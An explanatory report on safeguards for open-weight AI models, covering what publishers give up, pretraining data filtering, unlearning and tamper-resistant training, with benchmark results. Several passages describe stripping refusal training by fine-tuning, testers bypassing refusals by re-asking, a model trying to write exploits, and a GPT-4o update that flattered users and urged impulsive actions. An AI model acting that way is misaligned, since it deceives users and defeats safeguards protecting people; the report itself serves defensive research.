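# Technical safeguards for open-weight AI models, from training data to post-release monitoring

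## What changes when a model's weights are published?

An open-weight AI model is one whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples from late 2026 include Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Amazon's Ergo. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a service, as Anthropic does with Claude. Most established ways to prevent misuse depend on that service. A developer that publishes its weights gives up those methods, and the remaining technical safeguards have to be built into the model, applied when the developer tests and releases it, or used to trace copies afterwards.

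### Weights, training and access

A language model consists of fairly short code and a very long list of numbers called weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on open-weight AI, describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to TechInformed.

Training sets a model's weights in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence suggesting that the model acquires most of its core knowledge in this phase. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but doesn't yet behave like an assistant.

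Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes a pretrained model on a broad set of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning. In that step, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Developers use this later phase to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can run the same sort of training again with different examples.

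Developers can give people access to a model with or without giving them its weights. With a closed-weight model, users send text to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface, a channel for requests between programs). The model runs there, and users receive only its output. Users of an open-weight model can download the weight files. OpenAI, for example, directs people to download its open-weight gpt-oss models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and lists programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp that run the files on a user's own hardware.

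People often call such models "open source", but the term is inaccurate for most of them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for releases that include more than the weights, since most developers hold back the training data and the training pipeline. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe it requires. A Swiss public consortium has released a fully open model, with its weights, data and training code. Licences also vary. Kimi K3's allows use, modification and redistribution but requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

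These distinctions matter little for misuse, because the weights and some code are enough to run and change the model. They matter more for outside checking, because nobody outside the company can inspect the training data unless it is released.

### What the developer gives up

A closed-weight developer has about five protections that depend on controlling access. The table draws on Casper and colleagues, Tse and colleagues, and *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models.

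| Protection | While the weights are closed | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Separate classifiers screen requests and replies on the developer's servers | The developer can ship filters with the model, but whoever runs it can switch them off |
| Identity checks | The developer can ask who its customers are and ban an account | A downloaded copy has no accounts, and its holder can pass it on |
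| Usage monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to a user | The developer sees nothing of what happens on private machines |
| Patching | One change on the server reaches every user | A fix reaches only the people who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off or restore an earlier version | Halting downloads slows the spread, but existing copies keep working |

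A company that also offers its open model through its own API can keep all five protections there, but users can avoid them by running the published weights elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases that show why it is useful to be able to patch or withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Before launch, offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, and OpenAI went ahead although some of its expert testers thought the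 model felt slightly off.

The other release is gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If it had carried a fault like GPT-4o's, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the copies they already had. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss model card* that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that it would have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. Tests before an open release therefore have to catch faults that the developer of a closed model could still catch in the first weekend of use. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should set their warning thresholds lower.

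Adversarial prompts work on closed models too, and several of the fine-tuning attacks that Casper and colleagues cite used APIs that companies offer for customising closed models. Tse and colleagues add that API providers have a limited view of what their customers finally do with the output. The difference between closed and open-weight models is therefore partly one of degree for filters and monitoring, but it is absolute for withdrawal, because developers cannot recall published weights.

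### Tampering, deliberate and accidental

Refusal training remains in place after publication because its effects are stored in the weights. But it is vulnerable to tampering, which is any change to a released model's weights or internal workings that can weaken its safeguards. Fine-tuning is the best-studied form. Other forms include pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging (combining the weights of several models) and quantisation (storing the numbers less precisely to save memory). Researchers have found that each of these can impair a model's safety.

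Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have also found variants tuned for malicious tasks. Such tampering takes little effort on a model of modest size. AISI estimates that undoing current tamper-resistant fine-tuning takes dozens of training examples and a few minutes.

Other people weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. A company might fine-tune a model on ordinary customer-service transcripts and find that it refuses less often. Tse and colleagues cite research in which benign, commonly used datasets eroded a model's safety training. Accidental and deliberate tampering call for different remedies. Someone who weakens a model by accident has no wish to remove a filter that came with it, so the filter is still useful to them even if an attacker could delete it in a moment.

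It is less clear how much skill it takes to deliberately tamper with frontier models. Serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and Tse and colleagues argue that this concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. That is true of the first modification, but they also point out that whoever makes a version without safeguards can upload it. Everyone else then only has to download it and find a machine big enough to run it.

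Some recent models' safeguards can fail with little or no tampering. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

### Benefits and documented harms

Much of the benefit of open weights comes from the same loss of control. A provider cannot alter or retire a model that someone else is running, which makes it dependable to build on. Users can also keep their data on their own premises. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) listed this confidentiality as a benefit in its report on open models, along with a wider range of participants in AI research and a market less dominated by a few large developers.

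Publishing weights also helps research. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, often requires the weights, and AISI relies on them for part of its transparency research. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model, and testers can attack it with the tools a real adversary would have. After DeepSeek released R1, independent researchers could study the safety of a system near the frontier. Until then, mostly the companies that built such systems could do this.

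Some uses would probably never attract a commercial provider. In one of Mozilla's examples, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In another, East African farmers diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal.

People disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both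 may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model overnight and most hospitals don't.

The best-documented harm is sexual abuse imagery. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove such material, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The IWF also warns that people can fine-tune generators on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the children in them again. Videos increased most steeply, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and about two thirds of the 2025 videos fell into the most extreme legal category, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual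 Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

These counts depend on where the IWF's analysts look and what the public reports. They cover AI-generated material in general, so they don't show what share came from open models, though the IWF does mention that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025.

The evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons comes mostly from tests of what models can do, with far less on what anyone has done with them. Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. (Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, has an interest in that conclusion.) They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models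 and tools already make possible, and it differs from one model to the next. A small speech model adds almost none. For a model that can break into a company network, the marginal risk depends a good deal on how far open models already are behind closed ones.

### How far open models trail

The gap between open and closed models has narrowed to about three months for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a different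 index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The estimate of six to twelve months that Casper and colleagues quote from older work is out of date.

The lag is somewhat longer for hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the main study, put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as reverse engineering and breaking cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In the attack that AISI describes in detail, which has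 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months earlier.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than tasks and the networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. The open models were cheaper too. A full-length run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

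A lag measured in months can correspond to a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 that summer, the open model looked far behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on the same 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so on 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

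By the end of the year, open models had made up much of that jump. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, still put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new, better-secured networks. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held while the level of ability that anyone can download has risen. It regards the lag as time for defenders to fix the vulnerabilities that current closed models can find before the next strong open model is released.

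### Where safeguards can still act

A developer who can't recall a model can still act at other points in its life. Casper and colleagues divide the technical safeguards for open weights into five stages:

- **Data curation:** the developer filters hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.
- **Training:** the developer uses methods that remove dangerous knowledge from the model or make its safeguards harder to strip out.
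- **Evaluation:** testers modify the model as a capable attacker would, and measure what it can then do.
- **Release:** the developer widens access in steps and watches how people use the model before publishing the weights.
- **Monitoring:** researchers and hosting sites work out which model a given copy descends from, where it has spread and what people have changed in it.

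## What can filtering the training data achieve?

In biology, filtering hazardous material out of the training data has resisted fine-tuning far better than the defences developers add after training. But it doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text that someone gives it, and an attacker who already has the right data may be able to reverse the filtering's effect for less than $100 of computing. AISI's safeguards researchers still rank data curation among the two most important techniques for open weights, alongside audits with full access to the model.

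### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning mostly added a thin "wrapper" over abilities that the model kept. Removing the wrapper takes few examples, because they don't have to teach the model anything new. If filtering kept the material out of the training data, an attacker has to supply the facts and train the model on them until it learns them.

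In one experiment, the researchers took models defended by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models could soon answer questions about hazardous biology again, even though the text didn't teach it, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. Models trained on filtered data got no better at those questions after the same fine-tuning.

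### How the filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues, who come from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, wanted a model that was ignorant of what they call biothreat proxy knowledge. This means facts about subjects such as virology and laboratory technique that bear on biological weapons but are harmless enough to use in public tests. They started from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on these subjects. Its creators also supply 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. The full pipeline had four steps:

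1. **Build a keyword list.** A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 of the proxy papers and picked out scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text. It then checked each term again for relevance to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178.
2. **Screen every document.** A document with fewer than two listed terms went straight into the training data. This cheap text search cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents.
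3. **Classify the rest.** A small language model, ModernBERT-Large, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain proxy knowledge. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Because the labelled papers were all scientific, they had added versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would recognise the same facts in other forms.
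4. **Remove and replace.** Documents above a set score came out, and other text took their place, so that filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens.

Running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. Generating example documents for the classifier took about half of that, an amount that need not grow with the size of the corpus.

The researchers also tried two simpler filters. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by keywords. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of documents in the annealing phase, a final stretch of training on higher-quality text. The "weak" filter used keywords alone for pretraining but added the classifier in the annealing phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

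### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a cloze test, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

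| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Proxy knowledge, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they beat chance by nine or ten points, perhaps because they could use clues in the answer options. Filtering hardly changed general ability, but these were small, lightly trained models that knew less than other open models of their size. Any loss of advanced biology knowledge might show up only in models capable enough to have that knowledge in the first place.

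The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the proxy papers themselves. They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood.

It isn't much in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats the same 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to restore the lost knowledge, and estimates that a single run costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues expect the dataset to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's data and tests cost more than $200,000 to create,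 and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. But nobody has measured how good an attacker's dataset needs to be.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use specialist information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a test of 1,000 biology questions with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each based on the abstract of a proxy paper. They posed the questions "closed-book", without the abstract, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because, although they lacked the specialist facts, they had kept the general reading ability needed to find an answer in a passage.

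Many people now run models as agents that search the web, so a model that didn't learn a technique in training can look for a paper that describes it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact on a single page, but it's less convincing when the model can compare twenty papers and explain why an experiment failed, since that is the help an untrained person would find most useful.

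Circuit breaking helped with this problem. Models with that defence did badly on the questions even when given the answer, and models with both defences did best across the whole range of attacks. The combination held up better when attackers put sixteen worked examples in the prompt or interfered with the model's internal activations. But no model in the study, including those with both defences, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it first and then supplied the passage, which is an obvious attack for anyone with the weights and a search engine.

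The researchers also tried adding false information to the filtered training data. They had Claude rewrite the proxy papers in two ways, one with subtle errors and one with so many that the text became nonsense, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and the models' scores rose on some tests. One explanation they offer is that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

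### Why other filters have done less

Anthropic's study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. It filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data and compared matched pairs of models trained with and without the filter. Filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, science, code or prose. It lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. By the same measure, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half the margin on multiple choice and most of it on the cloze test, though the two studies used different questions. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

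The work of Chen and colleagues also shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on its output. They compared six kinds of classifier using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous) with recall (the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, scored 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model, which was practical to run on the whole corpus, scored 0.94. When they filtered the data with the two in sequence, the model trained on it did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data, even though the combination should have been at least as good. They suspect that their test documents, which Claude had written, didn't resemble real web pages. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a poor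 filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

Filtering has been least effective against harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) tried to make models safe from the start by filtering unsafe web text, rewriting some of it in a safer form and adding examples of refusals. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the project's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on unfiltered data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. It was also considerably easier to manipulate with examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

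O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, meaning tendencies such as being rude or going along with a harmful request. The details of a laboratory method appear in relatively few documents, so a developer can remove most of them. But a model can be abusive using words and attitudes that appear throughout its training data. It may also need some exposure to abuse to recognise and avoid it.

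Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide some support for this view. They removed medical text from the training data and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The filtered models refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words, so a model can't use that shortcut to recognize it. For propensities, adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic documents to the usual training mix, apparently without needing to filter the rest for alignment.

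OpenAI's gpt-oss is harder to explain, because the topic there was scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that one implementation of filtering was ineffective on it, citing *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They suspect that results depend on the details of a filter, and complain that model cards often omit how much data a developer removed. The filter's breadth may be part of the explanation. In the work they review, removing a whole scientific domain gave durable protection but removing a niche topic did not, possibly because a model can infer a small missing piece from related material. The test conditions may also matter, because Wallace and colleagues let their biology model browse the web during its adversarial training, and any filter would show less effect on a model that can look things up.

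### How much harmless text a filter removes

Hazardous documents are rare, so even an accurate filter removes mostly harmless ones. The precision of a filter depends on three quantities:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of all documents that are hazardous, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags. Suppose a developer filters 10 million documents and the prevalence is one in 10,000, so 1,000 of them are hazardous. A filter with 98% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 980 of the hazardous documents and 99,990 harmless ones, so its precision is just under 1%.

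The table compares this filter with two improvements. The two-stage version sends everything the first filter flags to a classifier, which flags 95% of the hazardous documents it receives and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Illustrative filter | Hazardous removed | Hazardous missed | Harmless removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 1% false positives | 980 | 20 | 99,990 | 1.0% |
| One stage, 0.1% false positives | 980 | 20 | 9,999 | 8.9% |
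| Two stages | 931 | 69 | about 5,000 | 15.7% |

The second stage spares about 95,000 harmless documents, but lets through 49 more hazardous ones.

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had 98% recall and 44% precision on the researchers' broader test set. More than a third of the documents in that set contained proxy knowledge, so the precision figure is a poor guide to how the list performs on the open web. The strong filter removed about 34.5 million of 410 million pretraining documents. If one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents had been hazardous, more than 99.8% of those removed would have been harmless. The true share is unknown, because proxy knowledge is a broader category than dangerous knowledge and nobody labelled the full corpus. But O'Brien and colleagues accept that their false-positive rates are probably high. A random sample of what the weak filter removed included a news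 story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, an article on a college basketball tournament that Covid cut short, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

Many such mistakes do little harm, because web text is plentiful and a model loses almost nothing when an article about basketball is removed. Losing text on subjects close to the hazardous one is more serious. Rathi and Radford tried to reduce this loss by filtering individual tokens, so that a page on farming could keep everything except a sentence about a disease. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced medical ability, the intended target, as much as removing whole documents did, and it did less damage to biology.

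A model may learn a good deal from even a few documents that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is very sensitive to labelling errors. They compensated by lowering the threshold for removing a document and accepting more false positives. With enough training, even weak classifiers then made useful filters. Removing too much is probably the better error for an open-weight developer, who can't withdraw a released model that learned too much.

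### Does filtering hold up in larger models?

Several groups trained families of filtered models in 2026, all smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models, so any conclusion about filtering at the frontier is an extrapolation.

The immediate effect of filtering seems to grow with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted medical text. An unfiltered model could match their largest token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, and their largest document-filtered model with about 1/30. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which mainly proposes a model with removable modules, found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger filtered models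 fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on everything else.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same effect in protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences and which biologists use, for example, to predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and the training data for two prominent ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already excludes many viruses. In the new tests, an unfiltered model's predictions about viral mutations improved considerably as it grew to 3 billion parameters. A model trained without proteins labelled as viral improved only about a third as much, but did as well as the unfiltered model on non-viral proteins.

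The filter's effect varied widely between viruses, however. Most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The filter made almost no difference to predictions about the family that includes influenza. A developer worried about pandemics would therefore want to see the results for each family before relying on the average.

Evidence on fine-tuning is less encouraging than the first results were. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered model's performance on viral proteins by fine-tuning it for 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, which cost $47 to $79. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. When they also trained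 the model against medical text at intervals during pretraining, fine-tuning needed about 2.1 million tokens to do the same, roughly twenty times as many.

Model size explains only part of the gap between 100,000 tokens and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, since its attack was still about a hundred times longer as a share of pretraining data. The two groups also measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested when the model could predict the next token of a medical paper, which a model can probably get better at quickly by picking up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer specialist questions, which is closer to what an attacker wants. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the fastest learning rate for each attack, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate and acknowledge that better attacks may exist.

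Filtering's advantage over post-training defences also varies. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a common method for removing knowledge from a finished model. In their largest models, document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, while replacing individual medical tokens took 13 times as much. A developer that relies on simple document filtering may not get the tenfold advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance*.

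It's also unclear whether filtered capabilities are harder to restore in larger models. In the protein models, the amount of training needed rose steeply with model size, even as a share of the pretraining data, but in Rathi and Radford's language models that share fell. On present evidence, the main barrier is obtaining the right data, and computing is a minor expense.

### Cybersecurity, other languages and images

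Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question, because attackers and defenders rely on much the same knowledge. Someone who fixes a memory error needs to understand how an intruder would exploit it. Much of the skill is also ordinary programming, which developers don't want to remove from a model they hope people will use for coding.

Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they removed, along with virology and nuclear physics. They used research papers and measured how well the model predicted other papers, which tests familiarity with the literature, not the ability to break into a network. Their fine-tuning attack was also small, at about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of what filtering removed. Because open models are improving quickly at hacking,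 this is probably the most important gap in the evidence.

Most of these experiments also used English text. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* learned only from English documents, and the researchers suspect this is why it wrongly flagged some translation exercises. Missing harmful text in other languages would be more dangerous. An English keyword list could easily miss a laboratory protocol in Russian or Chinese, and a multilingual model might learn the method from it and explain it in English. Casper and colleagues name the number of languages on the internet as one of the main obstacles to filtering at scale, but neither they nor O'Brien and colleagues measure how much a filter misses outside English.

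For image and video models, the most urgent use of filtering is to keep sexual abuse material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe this as a widely accepted practice, and there are good reasons for it regardless of its effect on the model. As a safeguard against misuse, it has two weaknesses. An image generator can combine things it learned separately, so it may be able to produce abusive images without having trained on any. Data scarcity helps protect a filtered biology model, but it offers little protection here because some offenders already have the images they would need for fine-tuning.

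## Can training make safeguards hard to remove?

Training can slow attackers, but outside testers have defeated almost every safeguard that developers add to a finished model. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less capable. A more promising approach is to confine a hazardous ability to one part of the network during training and leave that part out of the release. This works much like filtering the training data, which is still the stronger baseline.

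### Why refusal training gives way

Developers designed refusal training to withstand people who can only send prompts, but someone with the weights can keep training the model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer acts once, before release, and the attacker then decides what to train on and for how long.

Ordinary refusals don't hold up well under fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, in five ways. Afterwards, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded 72.5% of the time on average.

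An attack is worthwhile only if the model helps with harmful requests and is still capable enough for its help to be useful. Most defences are meant to stop the model from helping, but a few are meant to make it lose its capabilities when someone retrains it.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge that a model already has. The developer needs a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of ordinary text, and trains the model to minimise a loss with two parts:

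loss = suppression (forget set) + λ × retention (retain set)

The number λ sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving normal behaviour. Methods differ mainly in how they suppress hazardous knowledge. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the model less likely to produce hazardous text. RMU, which Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random noise.

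Unlearning appears very effective until someone attacks the model. Tamirisa and colleagues applied RMU, an unlearning method, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on the WMDP benchmark, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, while accuracy on other subjects fell by only 1.5 points. After fine-tuning attacks, the average score on hazardous biology rose back to 64.9%.

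Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They argue that unlearning suppresses what a model outputs at release but does not limit how its weights respond to new training. To show this, they applied RMU to a small model that had never seen certain facts about 20 invented authors, with the aim of making it resist learning them. The model scored 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the text it could reproduce. Fine-tuning on further facts about the same authors raised the score to 0.257.

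Some researchers have tried to replace a model's hazardous knowledge with false information, for example about how to carry out a dangerous procedure. Casper and colleagues report that such edits don't generalise reliably and can unintentionally affect related knowledge.

### Disrupting internal representations

Other defences target the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activations on harmful material point in a different direction from before. RepNoise, a similar method, trains the model so that these activations resemble random noise at every layer. RMU also suppresses knowledge by changing activations.

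According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Circuit breaking did worse when Tamirisa and colleagues attacked it. It protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct well against hostile prompts, but after fine-tuning, 84.8% of attempts succeeded, more than for the same model without the defence.

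### Training against a simulated attacker

If ordinary defences fail because nobody prepared them for fine-tuning, a developer can attack the model during training and reward it for surviving. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They first applied an ordinary safeguard, then looked for weights θ that solve:

minimise over θ:  λ₁ · E[ L₁(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

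Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. The loss L₁ is low when the attacked model is still safe. The loss L₂ is low when the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations stay close to their starting values. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ balance safety against usefulness.

The training has two nested loops:

1. **Inner loop:** a simulated attacker takes a copy of the current model and fine-tunes it on hazardous text for 64 steps.
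2. **Outer loop:** the developer measures how safe the attacked copy is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will do less damage. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers repeated this 750 times.

Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would affect the outcome of 64 training steps takes a great deal of computation, so TAR approximates it. The developer works out the correction at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones.

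The choice of L₁ mattered. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible, it learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. They had more success rewarding high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over many possible words. With that loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in its 64 steps.

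Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the biology version against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Other subjects, before attack | Hazardous biology, before attack | Hazardous biology, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

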